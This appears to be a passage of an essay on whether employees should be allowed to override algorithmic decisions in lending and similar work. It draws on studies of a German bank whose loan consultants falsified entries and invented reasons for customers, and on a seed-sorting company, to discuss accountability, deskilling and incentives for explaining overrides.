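The participants had no private information, since the model used the same nine facts about each student. But if a shop manager knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales, the model doesn't, and she can raise its forecast by only 10, the forecast will still be 30 too low. Not everyone needs persuading to use an algorithm, either. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. An employer that offers a tiny adjustment only to keep its staff content is close to giving them a button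 that does nothing, and employees who find this out may trust the employer less than if it had refused them any control.

Authority may also affect how much people learn. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* describes an experiment by Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong in which 161 participants did online tasks that simulated work with a decision system. Participants who could overrule the system from the start were more motivated than those who got this power later. Early authority worked best when combined with incentive pay, and participants with this combination learned faster and performed better. The researchers believe these participants came to better understand how the system reached its decisions. The university does not report the size of these effects.

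This doesn't necessarily conflict with making new clerks build a good record before they get discretion, because the participants worked on simulated cases, where a bad override hurt nobody. A lender could do the same by letting new clerks override recommendations on old loans from their first day and paying them for accuracy. It should be careful about what it pays for, though. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan in which people were most likely to skip the AI's explanations when their bonus depended on repayment.

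### A German bank without overrides

Loan consultants at a large German bank lost their formal authority in 2017, when a system began to decide applications for personal loans of up to $100,000. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Strich, Mayer and Fiedler interviewed 39 of the consultants in 2019, as well as managers and staff at the software company. For *Let Me Explain* (2025), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić followed the bank until January 2025 and also talked to 15 customers.

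An early version of the bank's loan software only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. In the new version, consultants enter the customer's details, and the system approves or rejects the loan and sets the interest rate. Consultants can't override the decision, but they still have to explain it to the customer. The bank had blamed its high default rates on inconsistent decisions by consultants, and Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profits rose after the change.

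At a bank where a system made the loan decisions, experienced consultants felt demoted, and one described the job as that of a data entry assistant. The bank also moved front-desk staff into loan consulting, which they could do only because the system made the decisions. These newcomers felt promoted, although they had no more authority over loans than the experienced consultants and much less skill. One was glad to avoid long discussions with rejected customers, and another said that you can't actually make mistakes when the system decides.

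Some of the experienced consultants found a way to influence decisions anyway. One explained that the system rejected people who had lived in Germany for less than a year but didn't necessarily check how long they had been there, so changing one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval. The software company noticed such changes and introduced software to detect them. The company tolerates some changes, since consultants also correct honest typing mistakes, but it responds when it finds a cluster in one branch.

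Secretly overriding a recommendation by making a false entry is worse than overriding it openly, because nobody records the reason and the false entry may end up in the system's training data. A ban on overrides can hide some of them without preventing them.

Consultants also had to explain decisions that they often didn't understand. When the system rejected a loan, it produced a page of bullet points, but these often made no sense to them. One consultant was baffled when it rejected a customer with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation". Mayer and colleagues found that consultants hid these pages from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and gave more familiar reasons of their own, such as that inflation had raised the income threshold. In one meeting, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. When the customer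 replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

These consultants had to answer for decisions they could not change and often did not understand. Made-up reasons also harm customers, who can't correct the real error and may spend months trying to repair a credit history that was fine. Some customers said they would try another bank, but there were too few interviews to tell how many left.

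Holding people accountable for results can help when they are able to act. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people relied less blindly on automation when researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study by the consulting firm BCG of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when an AI was presented as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for the errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. People apparently check more carefully when they see the result as their own. But a consultant at the German bank who spotted an error still had to deliver the decision.

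### Loss of skill

The experienced consultants said the system had deskilled them. They mainly meant that the bank no longer used or respected their skill. Neither study tested whether they had become worse at judging loans. One consultant claimed the newer colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline. This claim is plausible because the newcomers had never learnt to decide on loans, but a consultant who felt threatened by them would also have a motive to make it.

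Never acquiring a skill may be a more serious problem than losing one. Bader asks who will have the experience to make decisions in five years if junior employees no longer do the work that develops their judgement. The German bank introduced its system partly because it couldn't find enough qualified consultants, and once the system solved that problem, the bank had much less reason to train new ones.

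Automation can also lead people to develop new skills. Mayer and colleagues studied a plant-breeding company where workers had judged seed quality by eye and by hand for decades. In 2017, the company decided to develop machines that would scan each seed and sort it immediately, so workers would have no chance to override the decision. At first the sorters behaved like the bank's consultants. When the managers who planned shipments asked why a machine had rejected so many seeds, the sorters cited colour, whether or not that was the reason.

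The managers needed to know which country each batch would suit, so they complained. The sorters began to study the machines' images and noticed features that might indicate, for example, late sprouting. They ran small research projects to compare these features with results in the field, and met the managers weekly. The managers ended up consulting them more than before. The bank's consultants had no such pressure to improve, because a customer applies for a loan only once every few years and seldom argues. LMU Munich's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* quotes Mayer's view that AI mostly changes professionals' roles and competencies instead of replacing them. The contrast between the bank and the seed company suggests that whether the change is for the better depends a good deal on feedback.

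Clerks can lose skill even when they may override any recommendation, because those who accept nearly all of them get little practice. Their employer might not notice the decline until the system fails. A lender could detect it, and give clerks practice, by having each one judge ten old loans a week without a recommendation. If a clerk gets about 80% right, 500 loans a year are enough to detect a fall of about five percentage points from one year to the next. Across an office of five clerks, the lender could detect a fall of a little over two points.

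### When other people pay for autonomy

Employee autonomy can be worth protecting even if overrides don't improve accuracy. It seems unfair to blame employees for decisions they had no power to change. It also seems wrong to make them tell customers something they believe is false, even if the system is right more often than they are.

Taking authority away from managers can also make results worse. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers' choices with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, while randomly assigned suggested completion dates raised it by about 4 points. The agency did better when it let managers decide which analyst handled each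 case and added some guidance.

The strongest objection to letting employees override is that the people whose cases they decide, such as borrowers, patients and defendants, suffer most of the harm from their mistakes and never agreed to this. In the lender's office, clerks who acted on all their hunches made about 148 errors a week, compared with 100 if nobody could override. Even if each error cost only the $1,000 that the lender forgoes when it turns away a good customer, the clerks' freedom would cost it $48,000 a week, or $9,600 per clerk, which is more than any office would pay for job satisfaction. In bail decisions, the harm from overrides included about 300 extra offences a year in one city.

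The objection is convincing against a right to decide other people's cases badly, but much less so against the rest of what employees want. A clerk can control the order and pace of her work without affecting who gets a loan. She could also refuse to present a decision she can't explain, and pass the case to a colleague who can, without having the power to reverse the decision herself.

Letting clerks decide some applications need not harm applicants if the lender chooses the cases well. When clerks decided only the 300 least certain applications, almost a third of the total, the week ended with about 90 errors, fewer than with no overrides at all. An office that wants to give clerks more discretion than this should have to show that it doesn't harm applicants.

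Some governments now legally protect people's ability to oversee AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), Vietnam has banned obstructing the mechanisms people use to oversee AI, and Malaysia has proposed requiring reviewers to have the competence and authority to overrule it.

### What employees give away with their reasons

Employees who record their reasons for overriding a recommendation can influence how the system works. If a clerk writes that the system misjudges seasonal workers, who miss payments in January and catch up by April, the lender may correct the problem for everyone. But her manager can also learn from the note how she thinks, and the lender may need her less once her knowledge is part of the system.

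At the German bank, a former chief executive of the software company told Strich and colleagues that the company knew very well what the consultants were doing, including when they changed an entry after a rejection. A log of explained overrides would contain much more information. An employer could use it to rank clerks, find the ones who disagree most, or build a case for dismissing someone. Clerks who suspect this will explain their overrides as briefly as they can.

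Knowledge is harder to protect, because it has no value to the lender until the clerk shares it, and it may have little value to her afterwards. Tan (2017), in *The Extrinsic Motivation of Freedom at Work*, analyses a similar problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. A closely watched worker never looks for a faster method, because she expects the firm to notice it and demand more of her in future. In Tan's model, the firm can restore her incentive by giving her more freedom, which lets her keep some of the benefit of what she discovers.

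Suppose a clerk at a lender earns a $20 bonus for each good override and makes eight a week, two of them involving seasonal workers. If she explains the pattern and the lender fixes the system, she loses $40 a week, or $2,000 over 50 weeks. But the fixed system might also correct three errors a week that the clerks had been missing. If each error costs the lender $1,000, it gains $150,000 over the same period. The lender could pay her several times what she loses and still keep nearly all of the gain.

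Once an employee has explained a pattern to the lender, the lender no longer needs to pay her for it, but if it pays her in advance, she no longer needs to explain the pattern well. They can get around this by trading one pattern at a time. The lender tests each pattern on past loans and then pays her, and both have a reason to be honest because they want to keep trading.

Whether a lender should have to pay a clerk extra for recording what she knows depends on the kind of knowledge. When an applicant explains a missed payment to her on the phone, the applicant is giving that information to the lender, so she has no special claim to it and the lender can reasonably expect her to write it down. A pattern she worked out over ten years of talking to borrowers is part of her own expertise, which she could take to another employer. Her salary pays her to use that expertise, but it is much less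 obvious that it also pays her to record it so that the lender no longer needs her.

Three terms would address most of these worries. First, the lender could promise to reply to every reason a clerk gives for an override, saying whether it will change the system and why. The clerks in the example make 140 overrides a week, so at two minutes each the replies would take less than five hours, and one reply could cover many similar reasons. Feedback helped the seed sorters improve, and a reply would also show a clerk which of her hunches had been wrong.

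The lender could also promise not to punish honest overrides, in which the clerk truthfully recorded what she knew at the time. It can't judge honesty by whether the loan defaults, because if she correctly approves 100 applicants who each have a 14% risk of default, about 14 will still default. The promise should not cover false entries like the ones at the German bank. It also shouldn't guarantee her discretion forever, because a long record of bad overrides is a good reason to reduce it. Reducing her discretion isn't discipline, and the lender could keep the two separate by barring managers from using her written reasons in pay reviews or dismissals.

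A share in the gains is the hardest term to write. Several clerks may notice the same pattern, and paying for each reason would encourage them to invent some. The lender could pay only for reasons that improve predictions on loans the clerk didn't handle, and put part of the money into a pool for the whole office. But a bonus wouldn't make up for losing a job, which some clerks may face. The German bank preferred to keep employees whose tasks it had automated, and moved some of them into better jobs. A promise to do the same, made before the lender asks for reasons, would probably do more than a bonus to persuade clerks to give good ones.
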